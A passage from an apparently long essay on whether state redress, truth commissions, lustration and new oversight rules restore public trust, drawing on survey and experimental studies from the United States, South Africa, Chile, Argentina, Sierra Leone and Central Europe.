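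For the victims, however, payment does not seem to have trivialised the camps. The low scores for relieving pain show that few Nisei thought $20,000 settled the matter, and about 40 per cent of the interviewees still mentioned anger or bitterness. Nagata and her colleagues think that redress moved people from blaming themselves to blaming the government. That makes the reported rise in faith in the government more surprising, since people who came to blame it might be expected to trust it less.

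The 1988 payment probably helped because it was the same for everyone who received it, whether they had spent a few months in camp or four years. It acknowledged the wrong without ranking anyone's suffering, though it was crude compensation because the damage to trust seems to have grown with time in camp. The 1948 law was more open to objection because officials put a price on each family's losses and then paid a fraction of it. Denmark has since also chosen a flat sum for Greenlandic women whom doctors fitted with contraceptive coils without their consent.

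Payments could also affect how the rest of the country sees the wrong. In the spring of 1942 most Americans favoured removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. By 2014 a majority called internment shameful, according to American Community Media's *Majority of Americans Say Japanese Internment Was 'Shameful'*. The article describes the YouGov poll as the first on the subject since 1942, so nobody can say how much redress contributed to the change. Only 37 per cent of those polled favoured the payments. *Reminders of Japanese redress increase Asian American support for Black reparations* suggests a likely reason is that many Americans may not have known the government had already paid. If so, redress is unlikely to have raised their trust in the government.

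### Payments for radiation exposure

In October 1990, the month the first internment cheques went out, Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. It covered uranium miners, people who had taken part in nuclear tests, and people who had lived downwind of the tests in Nevada. Officials had assured those living downwind that the tests were safe. The Public Health Service, which was also running the Tuskegee study, had examined miners for lung disease from 1950 without warning them of the danger.

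In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, as in 1988, Congress combined an apology with fixed payments of $50,000 for downwinders, $75,000 for test participants and $100,000 for miners. Claimants did not have to prove that radiation had caused their illness, which is nearly impossible for a single case of cancer, but they had to show that they had a listed disease and had lived or worked in a listed place at the right time. The Act fell between compensation and acknowledgment because it paid fixed sums, but only to people who had fallen ill. It was more generous than the settlement for the plutonium patients in that it reached tens of thousands of people rather than a dozen families. By the time it lapsed in June 2024, the government had approved more than 40,000 claims and paid over $2.6 billion.

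Congress revived the program in July 2025 in a large tax and spending law. The law raised payments for downwinders and test participants to $100,000 and extended eligibility to people from New Mexico, where the army exploded the first atomic bomb eighty years earlier. It also added people who had lived near nuclear waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claims must be filed by the end of 2027.

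Researchers do not seem to have asked recipients of fallout compensation whether the payments changed their trust in the government, as Nagata's team asked the Nisei. There is reason to expect a weaker effect, because eligibility depended on county, though the fallout crossed county lines. A family could receive nothing while neighbours in the next county received an apology and a cheque for the same cancer. The 1988 Act left few living survivors of the camps with a grievance about eligibility, because everyone knew who had been held there.

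## Truth commissions and trust in the state that follows

A government can pay victims only if it knows who they are and what happened to them. After a dictatorship, families may not know who took their relatives or where the bodies are, and the people who do know have strong reasons to keep quiet. Many new governments have therefore set up truth commissions, which are temporary official bodies that document a pattern of abuses over a period. A truth commission usually reports to the successor of the regime it investigates, whereas a public inquiry examines one affair, usually for a state that will carry on afterwards.

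### Amnesty in exchange for disclosure

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission became the model for many later ones. Apartheid ended through a negotiated settlement, and Graeme Simpson, a founder of the country's Centre for the Study of Violence and Reconciliation, argued that nobody can understand the commission apart from that settlement. Defenders of amnesty said the alternative was civil war.

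Under a 1995 law, people who had committed political crimes could receive amnesty if they disclosed fully and publicly what they had done. A police officer who had secretly killed an activist stood to gain from confessing only if he thought he might otherwise be convicted. His confession was therefore weak evidence of remorse, which the law did not require, but it could give the activist's family information that no surviving file contained.

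The political scientist James Gibson (2006) recounts in *Overcoming Apartheid* that the commission held hundreds of hearings and interviewed thousands of victims over about five years. He puts the number of amnesties at nearly a thousand, while others put it at 850. The commissioners documented lawless violence that the apartheid state had apparently authorised and paid for, including violence by a covert military unit, the Civil Co-operation Bureau. They also blamed the main liberation movement, the African National Congress (ANC), for abuses.

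As expected, the commission gave South Africans new reasons to distrust the old security forces. The new state, with its elected parliament and its constitution, could gain trust if people concluded that it would hold everyone to the same rules. Black South Africans had never had a vote in the old state, so there was little earlier trust to restore. The old and new institutions overlapped, however. The ANC now led the government, and many of the old police officers had kept their jobs.

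The anthropologist Richard Wilson considered South Africa's truth commission mainly a means for the elite to legitimise the new state, according to GSDRC's summary of his book *The Politics of Truth and Reconciliation in South Africa*. He argued that talk of forgiveness persuaded religious people, while armed gangs and local courts in the townships went on punishing offenders. Wilson may have been right about the motive, but that doesn't show whether the commission made the new state more legitimate.

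### What South Africans believed

Gibson's team interviewed 3,727 adults between November 2000 and February 2001, with a response rate of about 87 per cent. In *Truth, Reconciliation, and the Creation of a Human Rights Culture in South Africa* (2004), he explains how he measured acceptance of the commission's account. Respondents judged five statements, and he counted how often they agreed with the commission:

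- apartheid was a crime against humanity (true)
- the struggle to preserve apartheid was just (false)
- apartheid led to some abuses, but its basic ideas were good (false)
- a few evil individuals, and not state institutions, committed most of the abuses (false)
- both sides did unforgivable things (true).

The median respondent in each of the four main racial groups agreed with the commission on three of the five statements. The groups were Black, white, Coloured (the South African term for people of mixed ancestry) and Asian. Black respondents agreed most and white respondents least, but the differences were small.

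The fourth statement matters most for trust, because dismissing officials restores less of it when the institution was responsible. The commission blamed the institutions, so anyone who accepted its account in full had grounds to distrust the old police and army as organisations, whoever now led them.

People who accepted more of the account were also more reconciled. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Overcoming Apartheid* (2004), Gibson defined reconciliation broadly, to include political tolerance, respect for human rights, a lack of racial prejudice and acceptance of the new political institutions. In his questions about race he asked, for example, whether members of another group were untrustworthy. A high score could therefore reflect trust in people of other races more than trust in the state.

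By this measure, 56 per cent of white and 59 per cent of Coloured respondents were at least somewhat reconciled, but only about a third of Black respondents were (Hagan and Kutnjak Ivković 2006, reviewing Gibson's book). Among Black people who spoke Sotho, the figure was 17 per cent. The link between accepting the account and being reconciled was more than twice as strong among white respondents (0.53) as among Black respondents (0.23). In *The Contributions of Truth to Reconciliation* (2006), Gibson gave a "cautious and qualified" yes to the question of whether truth can reconcile a divided nation. He thought that accepting the truth might have caused reconciliation among white, Coloured and Asian South Africans, but did not claim this for the Black majority.

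One explanation is that people who had lived through the violence had less to learn from the commission. A white South African who had believed the old government's denials might learn a great deal from the hearings, while a Black South African whose brother had died in custody might learn only the officer's name. Similarly, people outside the wronged group responded more warmly than its members did to Canada's apology for the head tax.

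Gibson's separate research on the legitimacy of the new institutions was less encouraging. *The legacy of apartheid* found that support for democracy was not widespread and varied considerably between racial groups. People who accepted the commission's account were more likely to accept the legitimacy of the new order, according to a summary of his work in the Daily Maverick, a South African news site.

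He also asked about the rule of law, using four statements that set obedience to the law against convenience or some other aim. One was close to a direct test of legitimacy, since it concerned whether people must obey the laws of a government they had not voted for. It was the only statement on which most South Africans sided with the law. The table gives the average number of statements on which each group sided with the law, and how strongly support for the rule of law was linked to accepting the commission's account. A link of 0.25 means that support was a quarter of a standard deviation higher for each one-standard-deviation rise in acceptance.

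| Group | Sided with the law, out of 4 | Link with accepting the account |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| White | 2.4 | 0.28 |
| Coloured | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| Asian | 1.8 | 0.07 (not significant) |

Knowing more about the commission's work made no significant difference in any group. Among Black respondents, those with more confidence in the commission were, if anything, less supportive of the rule of law. Gibson suggests that amnesty may be the reason, because people who think the law should apply to everyone will struggle to admire a body that lets confessed killers go free. In an experiment within the same survey, most respondents judged amnesty unfair.

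### Why a single survey cannot settle the cause

Researchers would have needed to interview the same people before and after the commission's hearings to learn whether it changed anyone's mind, and Gibson acknowledges that this is no longer possible. In a single survey, a link between accepting the commission's account and being reconciled has at least three possible explanations. The account may have reconciled people, people who were already reconciled may have found it easier to accept, or something else, such as a liberal upbringing, may have produced both.

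People could also agree with his five statements without the commission having influenced them. A woman whom the police had evicted from her home already knew that apartheid was a crime. Her answers would count as accepting the commission's truth even if she had never heard of it.

Gibson tried to get around the problem in two ways. He first used an instrumental variable analysis, which supported his view that truth led to reconciliation. But this method requires a variable that affects reconciliation only through people's acceptance of the commission's account, and researchers can never fully verify that a variable meets this condition. He also made a comparison with a survey he had helped to run in 1996, the year the hearings began, and found that support for the rule of law had barely changed by 2001. As he points out, a flat average could hide gains among some people and losses among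 others. Still, without an overall rise, it is hard to credit the commission with increasing support for the rule of law.

Surveys in South America have the same weakness. *The association between Truth Commissions evaluation, emotional climate and institutional trust* (Mathias, Páez and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 4,442 people in six countries. People who approved of their country's truth commission tended to trust its institutions more (average correlation 0.23) and to see the mood of their society as more positive (correlation 0.31). Opinion of the commission accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

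Even that 5 per cent may owe nothing to the commissions. A truth commission is itself an official body, so people who generally trust officials will tend to approve of it. Suppose half of a population is trusting in this way. In the trusting half, 74 per cent approve of the commission and 74 per cent trust the courts and parliament. In the other half, 26 per cent approve and 26 per cent trust. Within each half, the two opinions are unrelated. The correlation across the whole population is then

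(0.74 − 0.26)² = 0.23

The published correlation can arise even if the commission changed nobody's mind. It is also compatible with a real effect, so it does not establish whether the commission had one.

### A visit to a museum in Santiago

Researchers can randomly decide who hears an official account of past abuses, though not who lives in a country with a truth commission. Balcells, Palanza and Voytas (2020) ran such an experiment in *Do transitional justice museums persuade visitors?*, using the Museum of Memory and Human Rights in Santiago. The Chilean state opened the museum in 2010, after two truth commissions, to commemorate the victims of General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship (1973 to 1990).

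In March 2017 the researchers invited 502 students who had never visited the museum to a meeting point on campus. Half, chosen at random, would take a bus to the museum and spend an hour there with an audio guide, and the rest would fill in a survey in a computer lab. Nearly half of each group didn't turn up, but the students didn't know which group they were in, so this is unlikely to have biased the comparison. The final sample was 264 students, most of them too young to remember the dictatorship. The table shows how the visitors' answers differed from the other students'.

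| Attitude | Scale | Effect of visit | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would support a military government | 0 to 1 | −0.11 | .002 |
| Satisfaction with democracy | 0 to 3 | +0.14 | .03 |
| Satisfaction with the government | 0 to 3 | +0.15 | .04 |
| Trust in the government | 0 to 3 | +0.09 | .20 |
| Trust in the church | 0 to 3 | +0.18 | .01 |
| Trust in the police | 0 to 3 | −0.15 | .07 |
| Trust in the military | 0 to 3 | −0.09 | .19 |

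Students who visited the museum became more favourable to democracy and less favourable to the institutions that had carried out the repression. The museum describes at length how a Catholic organisation helped victims, and the students also came to trust the church more. They seem to have adjusted their opinion of each institution according to what it had done.

The fall in trust in the police just missed statistical significance, and the fall in trust in the military is even less certain. Balcells and colleagues also tested many attitudes, which makes a chance finding more likely. After a correction for this, the 11-point drop in support for a military government remained clear (p = .02), but the gains for democracy and the government became borderline (p = .09).

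Only 59 per cent of students on the political right thought the museum presented information objectively, compared with 86 per cent on the left. Even so, support for a military government fell by 17 points among students on the right, whereas those on the left had given it almost no support to begin with. In Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiment on British inquiries, a verdict from a judge did not shift blame any more than the same verdict from a politician. The museum may have been more persuasive because victims' recorded testimony affected visitors emotionally. Only 13 per cent of visitors said the information was new to them, but visitors came away more disgusted, tense and afraid, and also more inspired.

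Students who had just toured the museum may have given the answers they thought its designers wanted, but this doesn't explain all the results. Visitors became more willing to pardon the perpetrators, by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 3, and students trying to please the researchers would be unlikely to give that answer after an hour of exhibits about torture. It is unclear how long the effects lasted. Most were in the same direction in later surveys, but only 131 students were still answering after six months, too few for precise estimates.

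Balcells has since repeated the approach elsewhere, with mixed results. Visits to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington increased support for democracy and human rights, and some of the effects lasted at least a month, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Do Transitional Justice Museums Change Minds?* (2026). An exhibition in Belfast on the Northern Ireland conflict stirred strong feelings but hardly changed visitors' views of the other community or of how to deal with the past. In *The Troubles and Beyond*, Balcells and Voytas (2026) link the limited change in views to the exhibition's balanced approach, which avoids promoting any one interpretation of the conflict.

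This complicates a lesson Gibson drew from South Africa. He credited much of the commission's success to shared blame, because people who admit that their own side did terrible things can more easily accept the other side's complaints. But the commission was even-handed only about individual acts, and it condemned apartheid itself as a crime against humanity. The Belfast exhibition gave a balanced account without reaching a verdict, which may have prevented conflict among visitors but also kept it from persuading them of anything.

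### A general's conviction in Argentina

On 26 March 2012, a federal court in Rosario, Argentina, sentenced General Ramón Díaz Bessone to life in prison for murder, illegal arrest and torture under the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983. The Latin American Public Opinion Project happened to be conducting a national survey at the time. *Fixing the Past* (Edwards, Gandhi and Grasse, 2024) compares people interviewed before the verdict with those interviewed in the nine days after it.

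After the verdict, the share of people who completely rejected torture by the police rose by 21 percentage points, and the share who completely rejected killing people whom some consider "undesirable" rose by 9. When Edwards and colleagues compared shorter periods before and after the verdict, the increase for torture ranged from 16 to 29 points. But belief that the courts guarantee a fair trial fell by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and by twice as much in the shorter comparisons.

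Respondents were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups might have differed in other ways. Edwards and colleagues found only small differences in background, and no sign that opinions were already shifting before 26 March. The annual day of remembrance for the dictatorship's victims, two days before the verdict, might also have affected opinion, but answers did not change that day. A bigger weakness is that the interviewers never asked whether people had heard of the verdict. Many respondents had probably missed the news, so a 21-point increase is surprisingly large for the 68th such trial in six years.

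The fall in belief in fair trials makes the rest of the result more credible, because people who were simply repeating the approved opinion would probably have praised the courts as well. Supporters of the old regime may have seen the trial as political, since the governments of Néstor and Cristina Kirchner had championed the prosecutions and activists had influenced the choice of judges. Supporters of the trials may instead have been thinking of how badly the courts had behaved for decades. The survey cannot separate these groups, because the earlier views of the people interviewed after the verdict are unknown.

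### When the state does not follow through

After Argentina's dictatorship fell, a truth commission documented the disappearances and a court convicted leaders of the junta. Under pressure from the army, the government passed a law in 1986 that halted further trials. In 1987 Congress exempted subordinates who had followed orders, and in 1989 President Carlos Menem commuted the sentences. By the mid-1990s, 89 per cent of Argentines had little or no confidence in the courts, up from 42 per cent in the first year of democracy. The abandoned trials can't explain all of this loss of confidence, because governments had also interfered with the courts in other ways. Large-scale trials began only after the Supreme Court struck down the amnesty laws in 2005.

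In Chile, two truth commissions failed to end the demand for trials. South Africa's government honoured the amnesties its truth commission had granted but was slower to deliver reparations and prosecutions. In 2003 it paid each victim the commission had recognised a single sum of 30,000 rand, about a quarter of what the commission had recommended. It prosecuted very few of the perpetrators who had not received amnesty, and in 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a judicial inquiry into whether officials had deliberately blocked those cases.

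David Backer followed a group of victims in Cape Town over several years, and Balcells and colleagues cite his work as evidence that discontent with such policies can grow with time. A broken promise of payments or trials, like an inquiry's neglected recommendations, gives victims a reason to distrust the new state that is separate from anything the old one did. It also weakens the next commission's offer, since perpetrators who see that silence goes unpunished have no reason to confess.

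Of 82 countries that became democracies after authoritarian rule or civil conflict since the Second World War, 66 prosecuted perpetrators at home, according to figures that Edwards and colleagues cite. Several cross-country studies link such trials with better protection of human rights afterwards, but studies that also consider truth commissions and other measures have produced more mixed results. Countries with a secure government and working courts are more likely to hold trials, so those conditions, rather than the trials, may explain the better protection. These studies also measure how governments behave rather than whether citizens trust them, and a government can torture fewer people without becoming more trusted.

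### Confession between neighbours

National hearings reach few people directly. Sierra Leone's civil war of 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 people. The truth commission that followed heard over 7,000 statements but largely missed the rural villages where much of the violence had happened. A local charity, Fambul Tok, brought truth-telling to those villages. After months of preparation, villagers gathered around a bonfire, where victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. The charity did not punish or pay anyone.

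Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi tested the program in 100 groups of neighbouring villages, half of them chosen at random to take part (*Can the Wounds of War be Healed?*, 2015; final version in *Science*, 2016). Trust in former fighters rose by 22 per cent and negative feelings towards perpetrators fell by about 30 per cent, according to J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*. Villagers also had more friends and helpers, and contributed more to shared projects such as clinics. General trust in the community did not change.

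The program also harmed people's mental health. Eleven per cent of people in participating villages had signs of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Depression was 47 per cent more common and anxiety 37 per cent. Both the benefits and the harm were still present 31 months after the ceremonies. Cilliers and colleagues point out that many truth commissions assume that speaking about the past heals people and so leads them to reconcile, but in Sierra Leone communities grew closer while many of their members felt worse. *The impacts of peace and conflict resolution interventions on mental health*, a systematic review, lists a South African study of 134 people that compared those who had testified to the country's truth commission, in public or in private, with those who had not. The study was not randomised, but it also gave no sign that taking part improved mental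 health.

Trust in the offenders rose in Sierra Leone, whereas trust in the police seems to have fallen in Santiago. One likely reason is that the former fighters confessed in person and went on living nearby, where people could watch how they behaved, while the Chilean police did not apologise to the students. A charity organised the Sierra Leone ceremonies, so that experiment is better evidence about trust between neighbours than about trust in a state.

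### Warranted distrust

The Chilean and Argentine results suggest that revealing the truth can strengthen a new political order while lowering trust in the institution responsible for the abuses. A fall in trust may only mean that people had trusted the institution too much, though researchers often treat any fall as harmful. Canini, González and Prem (2026), who studied trust in the police in Latin America, conclude that the spread of information, rather than violence itself, changes trust. If so, trust can stay high during the worst abuses because few people know about them, and fall when a commission publishes the facts, even if the police have since improved.

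Distrust is warranted when an institution is about as likely to deceive people as they think. Suppose people believe that the secret police lie in one case out of ten, and a truth commission shows that the true figure was four in ten. Trust falls, and people are better informed. Now suppose that reforms reduce the figure to one in ten, but people still believe it is four in ten. Their distrust was warranted when the commission reported, but it no longer is.

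By this standard, it is hard to say whether the students in Santiago were right to trust the police less. They had spent an hour learning what the police did under Pinochet, which is evidence about the police of 2017 only if the force kept some of the same people, rules or habits. The Argentine doubts about the courts had a firmer basis in the 1980s. Judges had ignored thousands of petitions for people the army had seized, and nearly 70 per cent of the judges who went through the new democracy's reconfirmation process kept their posts. Most of those judges must have retired by 2012, but the political influence on appointments was newer, and it gave even people who thought the general guilty a reasonable ground for doubting the courts.

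A rise in trust also needs scrutiny. The villagers in Sierra Leone trusted former fighters more after the ceremonies, but were no more likely to think them innocent or to expect them to stay out of future violence. Most of the fighters may have been harmless for years, and the villagers may have stopped avoiding them. Or the ceremonies may have persuaded villagers to be less careful around fighters who were still dangerous. To tell which happened, researchers would need a separate record of how the fighters behaved, in addition to a survey of trust.

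People can also forgive without trusting. The museum visitors in Santiago became more willing to pardon individual perpetrators but less willing to accept a military government. These attitudes are compatible, since someone can pardon an old man for what he did in 1975 without trusting the army to govern again.

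## Removing officials and binding institutions with new rules

A truth commission can name the people who carried out secret abuses, but the government still has to decide whether to keep employing them and how to stop later officials from doing the same. Lawyers call laws and oversight bodies set up to prevent further abuses "guarantees of non-repetition". Dismissals and new rules can give people a reason to expect different conduct because they change the institution itself, while a government that apologises or pays compensation is only promising to change.

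### Lustration in three countries

Lustration means screening public officials for past work with a secret police, which can lead to dismissal, publication or confession. The Czechs relied on dismissal, under a 1991 Czechoslovak law that barred former secret police officers, their informers and senior Communist officials from high state posts for five years. The Czech parliament later extended the law indefinitely. Hungary relied on publication. Under its 1994 law, judges checked senior officials' files, and anyone they found to have been an informer could resign quietly or stay and have the fact published. Poland relied on confession, requiring officials from the late 1990s to declare whether they had worked for the secret police. They could keep their jobs if they admitted it but lost them if they lied.

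David explains why each method might build trust. Dismissal clearly separates the new state from the old one. Publication ends the secrecy and makes it harder to blackmail officials over their past. It may also spare the government a worse scandal later, when a journalist finds what ministers had withheld. An official who confesses discloses the facts, admits that what he did was wrong, and accepts the new state's terms.

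### The informer at the ministry

David tested the three methods in May and June 2007 on nationally representative samples of 1,013 Czechs, 1,033 Hungarians and 1,004 Poles. Interviewers told respondents about a Mr Novak (Kovács in Hungary, Nowak in Poland), an expert who had secretly reported on his colleagues under communism and had recently got a job at a government ministry. The story varied in whether the ministry dismissed or kept him, whether he confessed or denied having informed, and whether his record, including his cover name, was published.

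Respondents were asked whether they trusted the ministry in general and whether they expected it to work efficiently, obey the law and stay loyal to democracy. Each of the four answers scored from 0 to 4, so the total ran from 0 to 16, with 8 as neutral. The table gives the averages.

| What people heard | All three countries | Czech Republic | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 8.60 | 9.62 | 8.72 | 7.54 |
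| Kept his job | 5.73 | 5.79 | 5.70 | 5.73 |
| Confessed | 7.63 | 8.29 | 7.69 | 6.94 |
| Denied it | 6.68 | 7.12 | 6.64 | 6.37 |
| Record published | 7.30 | 8.01 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Nothing published | 7.01 | 7.37 | 7.10 | 6.57 |

Dismissal raised trust by 2.87 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Confession raised it by a third as much. Publication had no statistically significant effect overall (p = .12) or in any one country, though its effect among the Czechs was close to significant (p = .06).

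A ministry that kept Novak scored almost the same in every country, between 5.70 and 5.79. Dismissing him added 3.83 points among Czechs, 3.02 among Hungarians and 1.81 among Poles. The Hungarian gain is surprising because Hungary had hardly ever dismissed anyone for informing. Confession also added the least among Poles, 0.57 points, just short of statistical significance, even though Poland was the Catholic country and had a law based on confession. David suggests that people used to official confessions judge them by a higher standard.

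Each average mixes several versions of the story. Half of the people who heard that Novak confessed also heard that he lost his job. If the effects simply add up, the ministry's score when he confessed and stayed would be about

5.73 + 0.95 / 2 = 6.2

and its score when he denied everything and was sacked would be about

8.60 − 0.95 / 2 = 8.1

By this estimate, people trusted a ministry more when it dismissed an official who had lied than when it kept one who had confessed.

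David also varied the order of events. Half the stories dealt first with whether Novak confessed, and the rest with whether his record was published. The averages were 7.16 and 7.15. But this is a weak test of whether confessing before exposure helps, because only a quarter of respondents heard a story containing both a confession and a publication. David found in a closer analysis of the Polish answers that confession did more good if exposure had not come first. That fits the experiments on stealing thunder, in which offenders who broke the news themselves seemed slightly more trustworthy.

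### From one informer to a purge

The finding on publication is weaker than it looks because respondents had already heard that Novak was an informer, so publishing his record could tell them only his cover name. David acknowledges that he was comparing shaming information with silence, and the result is little evidence of how opening an archive affects people who don't know what is in it. *Lustration systems and trust* (Choi and David 2012), a journal version of the study, reported that publication lowered trust in the official himself, while dismissal and confession raised it. Dismissal may have raised trust because people thought that losing his job was enough punishment for what he did.

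Dismissal was also a nearly ideal remedy in Novak's case, because he had informed for the secret police at an earlier workplace. The ministry had played no part in it, so removing him solved the whole problem. Dismissing one man would achieve less where the institution itself had deceived people, as at Tuskegee.

David had worried that dismissal would please opponents of the old regime and annoy its sympathisers. He concludes that it did not, because the effect remained when he controlled for how strongly people condemned Novak. Separate results for sympathisers would be a better test. Interviewers assigned the stories at random, so controlling for condemnation should hardly change the average effect, and it cannot show whether sympathisers reacted differently. The Hungarian figures offer some indirect support for his conclusion. Hungarians were almost evenly balanced between condemning Novak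 and excusing him, averaging 0.26 on a scale from −8 to 8, and dismissal still raised their trust by three points.

A vignette about one guilty man leaves out the main danger of a purge, which is that it may catch the wrong people. Václav Havel and Adam Michnik, dissidents who had files of their own, doubted that secret police archives were reliable enough for screening. Even a fairly accurate archive can produce many mistakes when most officials are innocent. Take an invented ministry with 1,000 staff, 50 of them former informers. The files correctly identify 80 per cent of the informers and wrongly list 2 per cent of everyone else. The ministry would dismiss 40 informers and 19 innocent people, so the innocent share of those dismissed would be

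19 / (40 + 19) = 0.32

David told respondents as a fact that Novak had informed, deliberately leaving out rumours and doubtful evidence. His results therefore can't answer this objection.

Critics also argue that purges repeat the old regime's methods. David cites Schwarz, who thought that dismissals helped the new elite hold power much as communist purges had helped the old one, and Horne and Levi, who argued that borrowing those methods made the new state less credible. In Poland, for example, a law that took effect in March 2007 extended screening to journalists, academics and others, perhaps 700,000 people in all. The Constitutional Tribunal struck down much of it on 11 May, the month David's interviews began. Poles may have credited dismissal least because they had just watched politicians overreach with it, though David's survey did not include a question about this.

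Real lustration has had less effect on trust than Novak's dismissal did. *Trust in Government and Government Effectiveness*, a comparative chapter on lustration and truth commissions, found that only early lustration was clearly associated with trust in government, and that later reforms had weak effects or none. Governments that acted early may have differed in other ways, so timing may not be the reason. But delay plausibly weakens the message that the government is breaking with the old regime, because a minister who dismisses informers in 2006 rather than 1991 has probably been working beside them and may be targeting a rival.

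Opening the files often changed less than reformers had hoped. Many informers stayed in positions of trust, and voters kept electing others, according to Justice in Conflict's *Lustration of Informers to Promote Trust* (2024). Having a file was also not conclusive evidence of a person's character. Lech Wałęsa had one, though he led the Solidarity movement against communist rule and became Poland's president.

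On 4 November 2026, Péter Magyar's government in Hungary put online the names of an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 communist-era informers. For the previous 36 years, researchers had needed permission to see most of the records. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary opens communist-era informer files* (2026), Magyar argued that the restrictions had made blackmail possible. The historian László Eörsi welcomed the release but warned that some people on the list never wrote a report and took great risks by turning against the authorities. The list is incomplete, because records survive for only about a third of the 150,000 people who informed. Former prime minister Viktor Orbán is not on it, which quashed a rumour, but his absence proves little because so many records are missing.

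A second release in February will give details on about 9,000 of the informers that, unlike Novak's cover name, are not already publicly known. Because pollsters know the date in advance, they have an unusual chance to ask Hungarians how much they trust the state before and after the release.

### Rules for medical research

American governments removed hardly any officials over the programs in this history, and Congress concentrated on new rules. No official was prosecuted for the Tuskegee study. Two senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, were convicted in 1980 of authorising illegal break-ins, and President Reagan pardoned them the next year. President Ford dismissed William Colby as CIA director, but Colby had been helping the Senate's investigators.

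In July 1974, two years after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study, Congress passed the National Research Act. The Act required any institution seeking Public Health Service money for research on people to have a review board examine each study beforehand. Regulations issued the same year required researchers to get informed consent. The Act did not outlaw withholding treatment, and its only outright ban was a temporary halt to most federally funded research on living fetuses. It also created a national commission, whose 1979 Belmont Report set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice that still guide the boards.

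Expert review alone would not have been enough. In 1969 government doctors reviewed the Tuskegee study and decided to continue it, with the support of local medical societies. The consent rule made the bigger difference, since researchers could not have obtained informed consent from men they were lying to. Outsiders also help, and every review board must now have at least one member with no other connection to the institution. But the boards mostly judge what researchers tell them in writing. Federal officials can suspend funding to an institution that breaks the rules. In 2001 they halted nearly all federally funded human research at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died.

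Nobody has uncovered another federal study like Tuskegee that began after 1974, but the rules have not prevented every serious failure. In the 1990s a Baltimore institute affiliated with Johns Hopkins studied cheaper ways of reducing lead paint in rented homes, and measured lead in the blood of the young children living there, most of them Black. A review board had approved the study. In 2001 Maryland's highest court compared the study to Tuskegee and criticised the board for helping the researchers get round the rules. The researchers' defenders replied that the homes were safer than most others the families could have rented.

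There is no evidence that the Act raised trust, and patients rarely see the review boards behind the consent forms they are given. In the 2002 survey, many African Americans feared being used as guinea pigs, 28 years after Congress made consent a condition of federal funding. The fear might have been even more common without the Act, but there is no survey from before 1974 for comparison.

### Rules for the intelligence agencies

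After the Church Committee reported, both houses of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees. Their power comes from control over funding, subpoenas and a right to information, but they do not approve each operation. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 required the agencies to report all their activities to Congress, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

The duty to inform the congressional intelligence committees failed its first major test in January 1986, when President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA director not to tell them. The committees found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine reported the sales. Secrecy also limits how members can use what they know. In 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans.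 Clapper said that it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was false but could not legally say so. The public learned the truth three months later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the agency's documents.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 went further. Presidents had claimed they could wiretap for national security without a warrant. The Act made it a crime for officials to do this inside the United States except under its procedures, and it let people sue if agencies spied on them illegally. It passed the Senate by 95 votes to 1, according to *How Watergate Changed America's Intelligence Laws*.

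A special court checks compliance. Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024) explains that the government must show the judges probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Chief Justice appoints the judges, who now number eleven. They normally hear only the government's side, though since 2015 they have been able to consult a panel of independent advisers in important cases. Targets almost never learn of the orders against them, so they cannot point out errors.

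The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) was only partly effective. No program like the CIA's mail-opening or the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King is known to have occurred since. But in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that FISA required. The *New York Times* exposed the program in December 2005, but nobody was prosecuted for it. In 2008 Congress legalised much of the program and gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped.

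Congress and the courts had also loosened the original standard. Before 2001, courts expected gathering intelligence to be the "primary" purpose of a FISA wiretap, so that prosecutors could not use the Act to avoid the stricter rules for criminal cases, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978)*. The Patriot Act of 2001 required only that it be a "significant" purpose. In May 2002, the surveillance court tried to limit prosecutors' role in FISA investigations, but a higher court overruled it that November (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

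The court also depends on officials telling it the truth. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The affair made many Republicans as suspicious of FISA as civil libertarians already were (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2023). Still, the inspector general uncovered this failure within about three years, while the deception of the Supreme Court over internment took four decades to come out.

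The future of Section 702 of FISA is uncertain. The section, which Congress added in 2008, lets the agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual orders, and this also sweeps in messages from Americans who correspond with those foreigners. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had improperly searched this material more than 278,000 times, including for people arrested at protests. Congress tightened the rules in 2024, for example by requiring FBI staff to get their deputy director's approval before searching for a politician or a journalist. But members could not agree on whether to require a warrant, and the section lapsed on 12 June 2026.

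Collection has continued even though the law authorizing it has expired, because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March. That approval ends on 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). No court has yet ruled on whether the agencies can rely on the approval now that the law has expired.

The argument over renewal was partly about the people in charge. Most House Democrats voted against even a short extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting intelligence chief. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called it irresponsible to expect Americans to trust Trump, Pulte and the FBI director with their privacy. Congress had written FISA so that privacy would not depend on who held those jobs, but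 Jeffries evidently thought it still did.

### Oversight the public cannot see

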